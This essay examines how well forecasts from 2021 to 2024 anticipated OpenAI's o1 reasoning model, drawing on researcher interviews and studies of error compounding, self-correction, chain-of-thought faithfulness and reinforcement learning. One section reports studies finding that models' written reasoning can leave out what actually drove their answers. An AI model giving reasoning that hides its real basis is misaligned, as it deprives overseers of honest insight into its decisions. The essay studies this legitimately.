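DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 80 layers. Roger estimated that with a billion times as much training compute, the best number of layers would be about 2,000, or 25 times as many. A model can get the same increase in steps by writing 25 tokens, or 250 if only one in ten contains a useful result. At that rate, 4,000 tokens give it 400 times as many useful steps as a single pass. Adding steps by making a model deeper therefore took far more compute than adding them by letting it write.

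Roger expected pretraining and slight fine-tuning to be enough for models to use written steps. Roger's main doubt was that reinforcement learning "might be much more powerful than I expect it to be" with enough compute. In that case, models might invent a denser language or stop needing written steps.

Roger was right about the direction but wrong about the source of the improvement. Reinforcement learning did prove powerful, but in o1 it made written reasoning more useful instead of replacing it. Sequoia Capital, introducing an interview with three of o1's developers, describes the model's chains of thought as human-interpretable and its ability to backtrack as emergent.

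A better-trained model might write fewer steps for a given task by finding shortcuts that fit within a single pass, just as Jones's better-trained Hex networks needed less search to reach a given rating. The limit on layers therefore doesn't determine how many steps a model has to write.

Some newer designs avoid the limit by letting a model continue its reasoning without turning every step into ordinary words. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* mentions several from 2024 to 2026, including COCONUT. Roger had expected such designs to lose to ones that reason in ordinary text. The calculation helped explain why a model of 2024 would benefit from writing at length, but it was not a good guide to how much later models would need to write.

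### Plans to bring search to language

By the summer of 2023, people at the leading laboratories were openly discussing how to combine language models with the methods used in game-playing programs. Brown, who had just moved from Meta to OpenAI, announced in a Twitter thread on July 6 that he would try to make the self-play and reasoning methods from poker and Diplomacy "truly general."

Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* quotes the thread but dates it to June. Brown wrote that if researchers could find a general version, "the benefits could be huge," even if answers became 1,000 times slower and more expensive. He asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

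Brown's figure of 1,000 was a reasonable guide to how much computation such a system might use. A chain of 10,000 tokens is 20 times as long as a typical 500-token reply, so a vote among 64 chains takes about 1,280 times as much computation as one such reply. OpenAI advertised o1's AIME score from a vote among 64 attempts, though it never disclosed how long the chains were. But Brown did not say in his thread how much accuracy the extra computation would bring, when to expect a general method, or how likely it was that anyone would find one. His statement about the benefits could have been true even if the project had failed.

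Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *Wired* in June 2023 that Gemini, the company's next model, would combine strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models. The first Gemini models came out that December, but they had not been trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought. If Hassabis was predicting a reasoning model, he was about a year too early.

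Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October that "to do really creative problem-solving, you need to start searching." His example was AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. The program had given the move a low probability, and only search showed that it was strong. Legg wanted language models to explore possible answers in the same way. He was describing what the models needed, and he seems to have had a tree search in mind.

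In an introductory talk he posted in November 2023, Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, said he wanted models to be able to turn more time into more accuracy, which they could not yet do well. He also asked what the equivalent of AlphaGo's self-improvement would be for language. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a general way to score answers, but that self-improvement might be possible in narrow areas where answers could be scored. This was a suggestion rather than a prediction, but it described o1's likely training better than most of the predictions did.

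These remarks gave outsiders new information. Earlier papers had shown that search and outcome rewards could help, but not that anyone would spend heavily on making them work for language. By the end of 2023, readers could see that OpenAI had hired a leading specialist for this purpose and that DeepMind had similar ambitions. That should have raised their estimate of the probability of a public reasoning model within a year or two. It gave them less reason to expect one that reasoned in a single chain.

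### Guessing what Q* was

On November 22, 2023, *The Information* and Reuters reported that OpenAI had made a breakthrough called Q*. The system could supposedly solve math problems it had not seen before, though Reuters put its level at that of grade-school students. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs* collected some of the speculation that followed, including a claim that OpenAI had "likely solved planning" for small models. More careful writers tried to work out the method from published research.

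Two days after the reports, Lambert (2023) proposed in *The Q\* hypothesis* that Q\* had three components. Tree of Thoughts, a method published that May, would have the model write several possible next steps and explore more than one of them. A process reward model would score each step. The model would then learn from the scored steps through offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed collection of examples. Lambert thought the "vast computing resources" in the Reuters report went toward having AI, rather than people, grade the steps.

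Lambert also observed that researchers had mostly used step-grading verifiers to choose answers at test time, and predicted that their "true power" would come from using them in training. Lambert was right about an important part of the method, which was to train the model on its own reasoning instead of only selecting from its output. The details fit less well with what outsiders later learned from R1-Zero, which got results similar to o1's by grading final answers, without a tree, and kept generating new attempts during training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about o1 to check Lambert's guess directly.

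The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a similar conclusion in the Understanding AI article. He guessed that Q* combined a language model with AlphaGo-style search and, ideally, reinforcement learning. To show why a model would need to search, he gave GPT-4 a seating problem with five tables of three guests. It made sensible choices for the first three tables, but then had only two tables left for three people who refused to sit together. None of its choices had been a clear mistake, but it needed to go back and try a different arrangement.

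Lee considered whether GPT-4 could backtrack by writing more text, but thought that this "wouldn't scale well." He preferred giving the model something like a backspace key and a record of the combinations it had tried. o1 used the method he had rejected, backtracking by continuing its chain of thought, where its earlier failures remained as text.

He also believed that a truly general reasoning system would have to learn new abstractions while working on a problem, and that this "might be a while." He was writing about something more ambitious than o1, so o1's release nine months later does not prove him wrong. But a reader relying on his article would probably have expected slower progress over the next year. He rejected the form of reasoning that worked, even though he knew the relevant papers and had the right company in mind.

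### How representative are these texts?

People search for old predictions after they know what happened, so the successful ones are easier to find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents Kokotajlo's essay as remarkable because so much of it came true. If reasoning models had failed, the essay would be less famous, and somebody might instead be collecting texts that predicted the failure.

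How much this matters depends on how many people made similar forecasts. Suppose that each scenario had a 1% chance of describing reasoning models by luck. Among 200 scenarios, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.99^200 = 87%,

but among ten it would be only about 10%. Nobody has a full count. Detailed scenarios with dates were probably rare in 2021, since Kokotajlo wrote his partly because other stories about AI lacked dates and numbers. He also challenged future critics to produce a more accurate one from the same year with as much detail. That makes pure luck less plausible, but it does not make his views typical.

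The 2025 evaluation graded every claim in three years of the scenario, which prevents a reader from picking out only the best passages. Grading every claim doesn't correct for having chosen a famous text, though. Forecasting tournaments avoid more of this selection bias because they record every participant's answer before anyone knows the result.

The written record can also make reasoning models look less expected than they were, because people inside the labs had commercial reasons not to publish their best guesses. Lambert had been hearing "off the record" about verifiers that grade each step for six months before the Q* reports. Insiders who did speak publicly may have been promoting their companies' plans.

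The grades below compare each text with o1 as OpenAI announced it, using R1-Zero as a guide where OpenAI kept the method secret. The texts agree about the direction partly because the table leaves out any that never mentioned longer thinking. The table also includes Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on "unhobbling," which came out only three months before o1.

| Writer and date | Type of text | Direction | Method | Date | Size | Breadth |
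|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | Scenario | Right | Partly right: reinforcement learning, but on a game | Slightly late: 2025 | None | Broad, but only from 2026 |
| Lanham, August 2022 | Research proposal | Right, with doubts | None: discussed training as a risk | None | None | None |
| Roger, March 2023 | Forecast with a probability | Right | Wrong: slight fine-tuning | None for reasoning models | None | Broad, but about much more advanced AI |
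| Hassabis, June 2023 | Product plan | Right | Partly right: methods from AlphaGo | Too early, if about reasoning models | None | None |
| Brown, July 2023 | Research plan | Right, if a general method existed | Partly right: methods from games | None | Cost only: 1,000 times | Broad, as a hope |
| Legg, October 2023 | Claim about what models needed | Right | Partly right: search, probably over a tree | None | None | Creative problem-solving |
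| Karpathy, November 2023 | Suggestion | Right | Mostly right: self-improvement with a clear reward | None | None | Partly right: narrow areas first |
| Lambert, November 2023 | Guess about Q* | Right | Partly right: training on reasoning, but with trees and graded steps | None | None | Mainly mathematics and similar reasoning |
| Lee, late 2023 | Guess about Q* | Right | Partly right: reinforcement learning, but rejected backtracking in text | Vague: general reasoning "might be a while" | None | Broad, but only after a new architecture |
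| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Prediction | Right | Right | Vague: by the end of 2027 | A possibility only | Broad |

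## What OpenAI's own researchers expected

Outsiders trying to guess OpenAI's plans in 2023 had published papers and a few leaks. OpenAI's researchers also had the results of their own experiments, including the failures. If o1 surprised them, it is hard to argue that an outsider should have foreseen it. Most of the evidence of what the researchers expected comes from interviews they gave after o1 had succeeded, and Noam Brown gave the fullest accounts.

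### A conversation in late 2021

In late 2021, before joining OpenAI, Brown had a meal with Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist at the time. Sutskever asked when Brown expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that he had said it was quite far away, because somebody would first have to find a very general way for AI to reason. Language models were general, but they responded instantly. He thought more training would improve them, but that reaching superintelligence that way might cost a quadrillion dollars.

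Sutskever agreed that larger training runs would not be enough, but thought the missing piece might not be so hard to find. Brown said in 2025 that he had been "convinced incorrectly" that it would take a long time. He had expected the problem to take at least a decade, and it took two or three years, according to TubeGraph's summary of Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1* (2024), an interview recorded the day before o1's full release.

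Even a forecast of ten years leaves some room for an early success. If Brown had expected an average wait of ten years, with the same chance of success at any moment, he would have given a probability of

1 − e^(−2.75/10) = 24%

to a solution within the two and three-quarter years before OpenAI announced o1. But he seems to have meant ten years as a minimum, which implies a lower probability.

Brown's mistake is informative because he knew better than almost anyone how much thinking time could help. He estimated that in the games he had worked on, it was equivalent to making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. He was right about the direction but badly wrong about the date. His experience with games probably contributed to the error. Tree search worked in Go but not in poker, and the poker methods break down in games with many more hidden possibilities, such as Stratego. If each new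 game needed its own method, a method for everything people write about would seem very far off. According to TubeGraph, he had also noticed language models struggling to draw a tic-tac-toe board or choose good moves.

Sutskever had some published grounds for optimism, having coauthored the 2020 paper on GPT-f, a theorem prover that improved by training on its own proofs. He and others at OpenAI were also working on reinforcement learning for language models, though Brown did not know this at the time. After joining the company, Brown read internal documents from 2021, 2022 and earlier, and was impressed by how clearly Sutskever had seen what was needed. Sutskever deserves credit for being closer on the timing. But in saying "maybe it's not that hard", he did not forecast a particular method by a particular date, and the quote comes from Brown's account.

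Interviews Brown gave before anyone knew the outcome confirm one part of his account, that he saw the method as unsolved. He told Imbue in February 2023 that using extra computation at inference time was a "big open question." On No Priors, also while he was at Meta, he called the choice of a promising approach "the trillion dollar question." He described step-by-step prompting as a baseline that copied the reasoning people write down, and wondered whether a model could improve on that reasoning at each step. He didn't mention a decade in either interview, so that figure depends on his memory.

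### From early attempts to "signs of life"

The hosts of Latent Space mentioned what they called an unconfirmed rumor that Sutskever's work after GPT-3 was code-named GPT-Zero. Brown did not confirm it, but he said that the early work had some success and that later researchers built on it, although it did not produce a reasoning model.

Soon after o1's release, Brown and two colleagues described the later stages in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown said that much of the research over the years had not worked out, but that OpenAI's leaders kept investing because they believed something in this direction had to work.

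Lightman was less confident. By then Lightman had been at OpenAI for about two and a half years, mostly trying to make language models better at mathematics. That work included several specialized systems and the 2023 paper on grading each step of a solution. Then a model trained with an early version of o1's method scored higher on the mathematics tests than any of those systems. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back to look for another approach.

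Lightman had not expected to see this from a model that simply predicts one token after another. Timothy B. Lee expressed a similar doubt in late 2023, and it looks more reasonable given that Lightman, who had spent years working on the problem at OpenAI, had shared it.

Brown, who had announced his plans publicly when he joined in July 2023, said that he and his colleagues had discussed at length how to get a model to backtrack, notice mistakes and try different approaches. Eventually they decided to try letting it think for longer, as a baseline. The model then developed these abilities without anyone designing them individually. Lightman recalled that Brown repeatedly asked why they didn't let the model think longer, and that the results improved each time they did.

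None of the three explained how they trained the model to make good use of the extra time. But their account shows that people inside the project had wanted a model that could backtrack, and discovered only by experiment that longer thinking would produce this important part of o1's behavior.

Brown dates the first "very conclusive signs of life" to around October or November 2023, though he describes the progress as gradual. OpenAI announced o1 10 or 11 months later. News reports about Q* in late November 2023 give Brown's date some independent support. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* says that Jerry Tworek, who joined OpenAI in 2019, worked on the reasoning approach known first as Q-Star and Strawberry and eventually as o1.

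The gap between what insiders and outsiders could know was therefore probably much larger at the end of 2023 than a year earlier. At the end of 2022, OpenAI had years of relevant work but apparently no decisive result. A year later, Brown was convinced that the company had found the next major way to improve AI, while outsiders were trying to interpret a rumor about grade-school mathematics.

### What the researchers disagreed about

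Researchers at OpenAI disagreed about the purpose of the work. Many were interested in reinforcement learning because they expected to run short of training data before they ran short of compute, a limit they called the "data wall." A model can attempt a single problem many times, so training on its own attempts gets more out of limited data. They saw the new method mainly as a more efficient way to train, and longer thinking at test time as secondary.

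Brown said on No Priors that it wasn't clear data was the bottleneck, and that he was more worried about the cost of training. He guessed that the largest models then cost about $50 million to train and that developers could spend perhaps 100 times more before the cost became unrealistic, while spending per query had much more room to grow.

These two motives led to compatible research but implied different predictions. Brown had foreseen the direction without knowing the method, while some of his new colleagues were developing much of the method but didn't expect test-time compute to matter so much. An outsider who interviewed either group in early 2023 would have learned only part of the idea behind o1.

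After the first strong results, the researchers argued about how important the results were and whether the method would work on other kinds of problems. OpenAI had less compute in 2023 than it does now, so expanding the project meant taking resources from other projects. Brown says the decision was controversial and made some people unhappy. He credits the company with recognizing what it had found and investing heavily in it.

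One researcher left OpenAI for a competing lab after the discovery but before the announcement, and later told Brown that they had thought OpenAI was making too much of the work. They changed their mind when o1 came out and their new colleagues treated it as a major advance and reorganized their research around it. If the story is accurate, even someone with access to OpenAI's early results could miss the importance of reasoning models, and at least one competitor had probably not made them a high priority. But the story is secondhand, the researcher is unnamed, and Brown is recounting events that support his own judgment.

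Even at the launch, the team was unsure how people would react. Brown told Sequoia Capital that there had been a big internal debate about whether users would be impressed by o1's mathematics or disappointed that it wasn't better at everything. He had also wondered whether readers would understand why the test-time compute results mattered, and was surprised that so many did.

The researchers were also cautious about how broadly o1's abilities would apply. Akkaya hoped that the backtracking they saw in mathematics would carry over to other subjects, but did not know whether it would. Lightman said o1 was already better than Lightman at mathematics but worse at software engineering. A year later, *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), a MAD Podcast interview with Tworek, described o1 as a technology demonstration that was good at puzzles.

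### The limits of interviews after a success

People who worked on a successful project have reason to remember its results as clearer and its leaders as wiser than they seemed at the time, so Brown's praise for OpenAI's leadership calls for some caution. His admission that he was wrong about the date is more credible because it doesn't make him look good. Lightman's doubts are also more credible than the praise.

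The interviews also contain little about the ideas that failed. Brown says OpenAI's leaders were convinced that research in this direction would eventually work, but their conviction is impressive only if they weren't equally convinced of many ideas that failed. Akkaya joined OpenAI's robotics team believing that robotics was the way to AGI, and admits to having been wrong about the path several times. Without a list of the other research directions the company pursued, nobody can say how reliable its leaders' convictions were.

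Brown's pessimism in 2021 also wasn't necessarily the best expert judgment of the time. Sutskever's estimate at the same meal was shorter, so the two disagreed about the timing even though they agreed about what was missing. Brown may have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In late 2017 he said he was more than 90% confident that AI would not write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, a 2026 interview, he said that this prediction was not looking good.

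### Could it have worked earlier?

Brown said that the right approach would have worked 20 years earlier, which seems to contradict his remark that GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing from reasoning.

The remarks are compatible because they concern different systems. Brown made the first on No Priors about his poker program Pluribus. Pluribus learned by playing against itself, so it needed neither a huge computer nor a large collection of human examples. By his estimates, the largest language models of the time cost more than 300,000 times as much to train. With a good idea, someone could have built Pluribus on much older computers, but not a modern language model. His remark about poker is therefore not evidence that language models like o1 could have arrived decades earlier.

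In principle, enough reinforcement learning might have made the language model unnecessary, but Brown told The Transcript Desk that this has not been practical so far. AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo without learning from human games, but a similar attempt at the video game StarCraft did not work very well. For language models, the knowledge gained from human text has been extremely important.

Brown said he had not measured how capable a model has to be before it benefits from reasoning, but his claim about GPT-2 fits the STaR experiments, in which that model was too weak to start the self-training loop. The hosts of Latent Space made the stronger claim that reasoning models could only have appeared after GPT-4, while Brown said they could have come earlier. The hosts call their claim "unablated," meaning that nobody has tested it by trying the method without the later models.

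Research fashions may have caused some of the delay. Brown says that from about 2017 to 2021, most reinforcement learning researchers wanted programs to learn from scratch, and some saw human data as a kind of impurity. Then GPT-3 succeeded without much reinforcement learning, and many people lost faith in the technique. As a result, few researchers were interested in combining reinforcement learning with language models just as the models were becoming good enough to make it worthwhile.

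Neglect was only part of the explanation. Brown also says that better and faster models made experiments easier, and that the researchers needed time to try different ideas. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and OpenAI had its first conclusive results in late 2023. If GPT-3 was already capable enough, which nobody has shown, a better-informed effort might have produced such results up to about three years earlier.

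## Evidence in 2022 and 2023 that pointed the other way

Alongside the successes and optimistic predictions, good studies showed language models failing at what o1 later did well, such as carrying out long calculations correctly and finding their own mistakes. Most of these studies came out during 2023, so the published case against expecting a reasoning model was stronger at the end of that year than at the start.

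### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that long outputs from language models will almost certainly go wrong. He included the argument in his slides for the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a public debate in March 2023. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

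(1 − e)ⁿ.

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 500-token answer is correct only 0.7% of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to 8%. A 10,000-token chain of thought would have an even chance of being correct only if the model made no more than about one error per 14,000 tokens. LeCun also wrote, in posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can lower the error rate but can't eliminate the problem. If he was right, longer chains of thought would mostly give a model more chances to fail.

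Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. The last one matters most for reasoning models. Suppose that a model that has gone wrong gets back on course with probability *c* at each token. If *s* is the probability that it is on course now, the probability after the next token is

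(1 − e) × s + c × (1 − s).

Over a long answer, this settles at c / (c + e) instead of falling to zero. With an error rate of 1%, the results are:

| Chance of repair at each token | On course after 500 tokens | On course after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |

If a model has a 5% chance of repairing a mistake at each token, the average mistake lasts 20 tokens, or about a sentence. A model that corrects itself at this rate loses almost no accuracy by writing for longer.

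This answer was available in 2023. In *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum discussion from the early days of GPT-4, one participant replied that "inner monologue works," because a model can write down a wrong estimate and then revise it. A defender of LeCun's argument thought that teaching a model to recover from its mistakes would take a collection of them, with human corrections, many times larger than the internet, and that such a collection would probably never exist. But another commenter noted that the problem affects only systems that learn purely by imitation, whereas people learn from the results of their own actions.

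That comment came close to the solution. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, including their mistakes, and a chain that recovers from a mistake can still earn the reward. STaR had already trained a model on its own successful chains in 2022, but nobody had shown that such training could make a model correct its mistakes often enough to matter.

LeCun has not given up his conclusion. Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, but he repeated his conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. By May 2026, he was emphasizing that language models can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026).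 *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still measures quality using the original assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes a different assumption, arguing that errors are concentrated in a small number of key tokens, so accuracy falls much more slowly than the formula implies.

### Long multiplication and logic puzzles

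Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) supported LeCun's pessimism with experiments in *Faith and Fate*. They tested models on three kinds of problem that take many dependent steps: long multiplication, puzzles about which person lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total without taking two neighbors. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. As the problems grew, accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero.

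Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications to see whether the models merely lacked training. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on the worked steps gave the same result. They then continued both kinds of training long after accuracy had stopped improving, which cost $90,000, and the model still failed on larger problems.

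The models usually got single steps right, but wrong numbers from earlier steps caused errors in later ones. In one set of multiplications larger than those in training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working with at least one error. This suggested that the models were recalling familiar patterns instead of carrying out the procedure. Dziri and colleagues concluded that telling a model to work step by step could not solve the problem.

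They also proved a version of the compounding argument that allows for repair. In this version, the long-run chance of success is at most c / (c + e), the same limit as above. They then assumed that *c* was tiny, because a model that continues from a wrong number will reach the right one only by luck. This assumption is reasonable for a model that never rereads its work, but it doesn't cover one that does and notices the mistake.

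A close reader could also have noticed that the worked steps in the training data were always correct, so they contained no examples of finding and fixing an error. The experiments were strong evidence against learning to reason by imitating perfect solutions, but they didn't test reinforcement learning. Dziri and colleagues recommended adding planning modules or methods for refining an answer. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) later distinguished between whether a model has learned to plan and whether it can carry out a plan without compounding errors.

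### Models that could not find their own mistakes

If everything depended on models fixing their mistakes, the obvious experiment was to ask a model to check its work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
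|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Every model did worse after reviewing its own answers, and rewording the request didn't change this. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

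Earlier papers had reported that self-correction worked, but some had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Random guessing with the same help would have done almost as well. Each question has five options, so a program that replaced wrong answers with random guesses, never repeating one, would fix half of them within two tries and reach 87.9%.

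The tests also gave self-correction little room to help. GPT-4 started with about 21 correct answers for every wrong one on GSM8K, so to break even it had to fix wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoiled correct ones. On the AIME, where GPT-4o gets only 9.3% right, it could break even by fixing wrong answers at a tenth of the rate at which it spoiled correct ones. But high starting accuracy doesn't explain Llama 2's loss of more than 18 points in one review, since it needed a ratio of only 1.6 to break even.

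Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct an answer wouldn't give the right one immediately. One reply is that checking can be easier than solving, as when a student substitutes a possible solution into an equation. The model can also use more steps for the check than it had for its first attempt. Both points could have been made in 2023, and Lightman and colleagues had used their verifier to show in May that training could make a model much better at judging mathematical steps. Huang and colleagues also recommended trained verifiers and outside feedback.

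Still, this was probably the best evidence against o1 at the end of 2023. It tested strong models on the ability that a long chain of thought most needs. No published study had shown that reinforcement learning would produce that ability in a general model, and even Lightman at OpenAI was surprised when it did.

Some forecasters expected this kind of weakness to last. In 2023 Jessica Taylor considered a puzzle that asks for 20 words with exact numbers of double and triple repetitions, which is hard to get right without checking. Taylor predicted that in 2025 models might solve that exact puzzle but would probably fail at something similar that people find easy. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor grades this prediction as false and admits underestimating progress, "especially from reasoning models."

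### Reasoning that might be for show

Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its answer. If a model settles on an answer first and then justifies it, training it to write better steps may not improve the answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model's answers depend on its chain of thought. They took chains of thought from a model with 175 billion parameters, cut them short or inserted a mistake, and checked whether the final answer changed. On three sets of school science questions, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the answers rarely depended on it. On the algebra problems that Ling and colleagues collected in 2017, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

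The algebra problems were also where writing out the steps helped most, raising accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the easiest science questions, the model scored 96% with or without the steps. It therefore seems to have ignored its reasoning mainly on questions it could answer without it. The pattern has exceptions, such as a set of logic questions where the answers also depended heavily on the steps but accuracy rose by only one point. Even so, the experiment gave little reason to doubt that written reasoning could help with hard mathematics.

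Larger models depended less on their steps on most of the tasks. This result was more worrying because it could have meant that chain of thought would become useless as models grew. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggested a simpler explanation, that larger models may already have learned what the steps would tell them. Lanham and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that the same model depended less on its reasoning for easier sums. If that explanation is right, a better model would still need written steps, but for harder problems.

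Later reasoning models described what influenced their answers more often, though far from always. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a cue in the prompt. When the cue affected the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. Nobody could have known this in 2023, but a forecast of o1's accuracy didn't depend on it, because a chain of thought can be useful without fully describing how the model reached its answer.

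### Reinforcement learning that stalled

Havrilla, Du and colleagues published the most direct test of o1's method, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, in March 2024, six months before OpenAI announced o1. They applied expert iteration, PPO and a third algorithm to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, mostly on GSM8K. The basic setup used an outcome reward.

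Expert iteration worked best when the models had already learned from worked solutions. It raised the smaller model's accuracy from 41% to 48% and the larger model's from 48% to 53%, but more than two rounds didn't help further. PPO reached its best results after about 60,000 attempts. Rewarding intermediate steps didn't help.

Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models hardly explored beyond solutions they could already produce. When the smaller model had 96 attempts at each problem, expert iteration seemed to raise the share it could solve from 72% to 80%. But a copy with half as much initial training on worked solutions could already solve 76%, so much of the apparent gain came from restoring variety that the longer initial training had removed. They thought new ways to encourage exploration would be fundamental to further progress.

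DeepSeek's later experience helps explain the result. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's first experiments, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, also failed to produce meaningful gains on the AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning worked only after DeepSeek moved to models with at least 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero also made about 90 times as many attempts during training as PPO needed to reach its peak in Havrilla and colleagues' experiments.

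Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because a small model with enough mathematical knowledge could benefit from the method. DeepSeek also applied it to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that another company had released in August 2024. The trained model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version tuned to follow instructions.

From Havrilla and colleagues' own results, a reader could have suspected that the plateau applied only to small models and easy problems. Larger models tried a wider variety of solutions, and models that explored more widely improved more. When the models had no initial training on worked solutions, PPO raised the smaller model's accuracy by 27 points and the larger one's by 38. GSM8K's solutions are also short, so training on it did little to encourage long chains of thought. No published experiment had confirmed the suspicion,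 but OpenAI had seen its first conclusive results about four months earlier.

### Promising methods that DeepSeek abandoned

Some of the optimistic evidence was misleading too. AlphaGo Zero pointed toward tree search, and OpenAI's 2023 verifier pointed toward process supervision. Lambert's guess about Q* included both methods, but DeepSeek tried them and dropped them.

DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to determine whether a step was correct. Automatic grading of steps was unreliable, and human grading was too expensive to scale up. Having to retrain the grader also complicated the process. They found step graders useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

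For tree search, DeepSeek prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged steps and trained a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer was. It then trained both models on the solutions the search found and repeated the process. Text allows so many continuations that DeepSeek had to limit how many the search could explore from each point, and this limit could leave it stuck on mediocre solutions. The second model was also difficult to train well. In Go, progress had depended on such estimates improving with repeated training, and DeepSeek couldn't reproduce this with language.

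DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove these methods can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into reinforcement learning and reported the best mathematics results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 5.7 times less processor time. OpenAI has not said whether o1's training used either method. The precedents may therefore have been a poor guide only to which methods were necessary, or to which would work first.

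Anyone who judged the value of test-time compute by where voting leveled off would also have greatly underestimated o1. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. A vote among 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens than R1 did but barely improved the score. In a long chain, the model can use what it learned from a failed approach, but separate attempts can't build on one another.

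### How many ideas would a forecaster have had to back?

The papers that led toward o1 are easy to pick out in hindsight, but in 2023 many others looked at least as promising.

Tool use produced some of the best scores. Havrilla and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which GPT-4 scored 84% on MATH by writing Python code to calculate and check its answers. OpenAI's step-grading verifier reached 78.2% on a sample of the same benchmark, and self-training reached 41.9% in "Beyond Human Data." The underlying models were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. But a forecaster who ranked the three by their published scores would have put self-training, the method closest to o1's, last.

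Other researchers were working on Tree of Thoughts, multi-agent debate (in which copies of a model criticize one another's answers) and agents that divide a task into parts. Roger had also considered models that reason in hidden internal states instead of words. These were among ten candidates, which also included voting, prompted self-correction, trained verifiers, more human-written solutions and reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of thought. Someone who thought all ten were equally likely to produce the next big advance would have had to back five of them for an even chance of including the right one.

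By the end of 2023, the evidence could rule out some of the methods on the list. The gains from voting leveled off early, and Huang and colleagues had shown that prompted self-correction made answers worse. They also found that, with nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for a simple vote, which made debate a poor use of computation. Tree of Thoughts was harder to judge. It usually relied on the model to evaluate its own partial solutions, and these results cast doubt on that ability, but Havrilla and colleagues still considered the method promising in March 2024.

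Removing voting, self-correction and debate leaves seven candidates, so a forecaster with no favorite would still have had to pick four to have a better than even chance of including o1's method. Someone who gave extra weight to expert iteration's success in games might have needed only two or three. These counts are rough, because the methods overlap and another reader would divide them differently. But going by these counts, even a forecaster who was certain of the direction would have been generous to give o1's method a 50% chance.

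A long list of candidates has the opposite effect on a forecast of the direction. Suppose that each of the ten had a 10% chance of producing a large gain by September 2024. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed was

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

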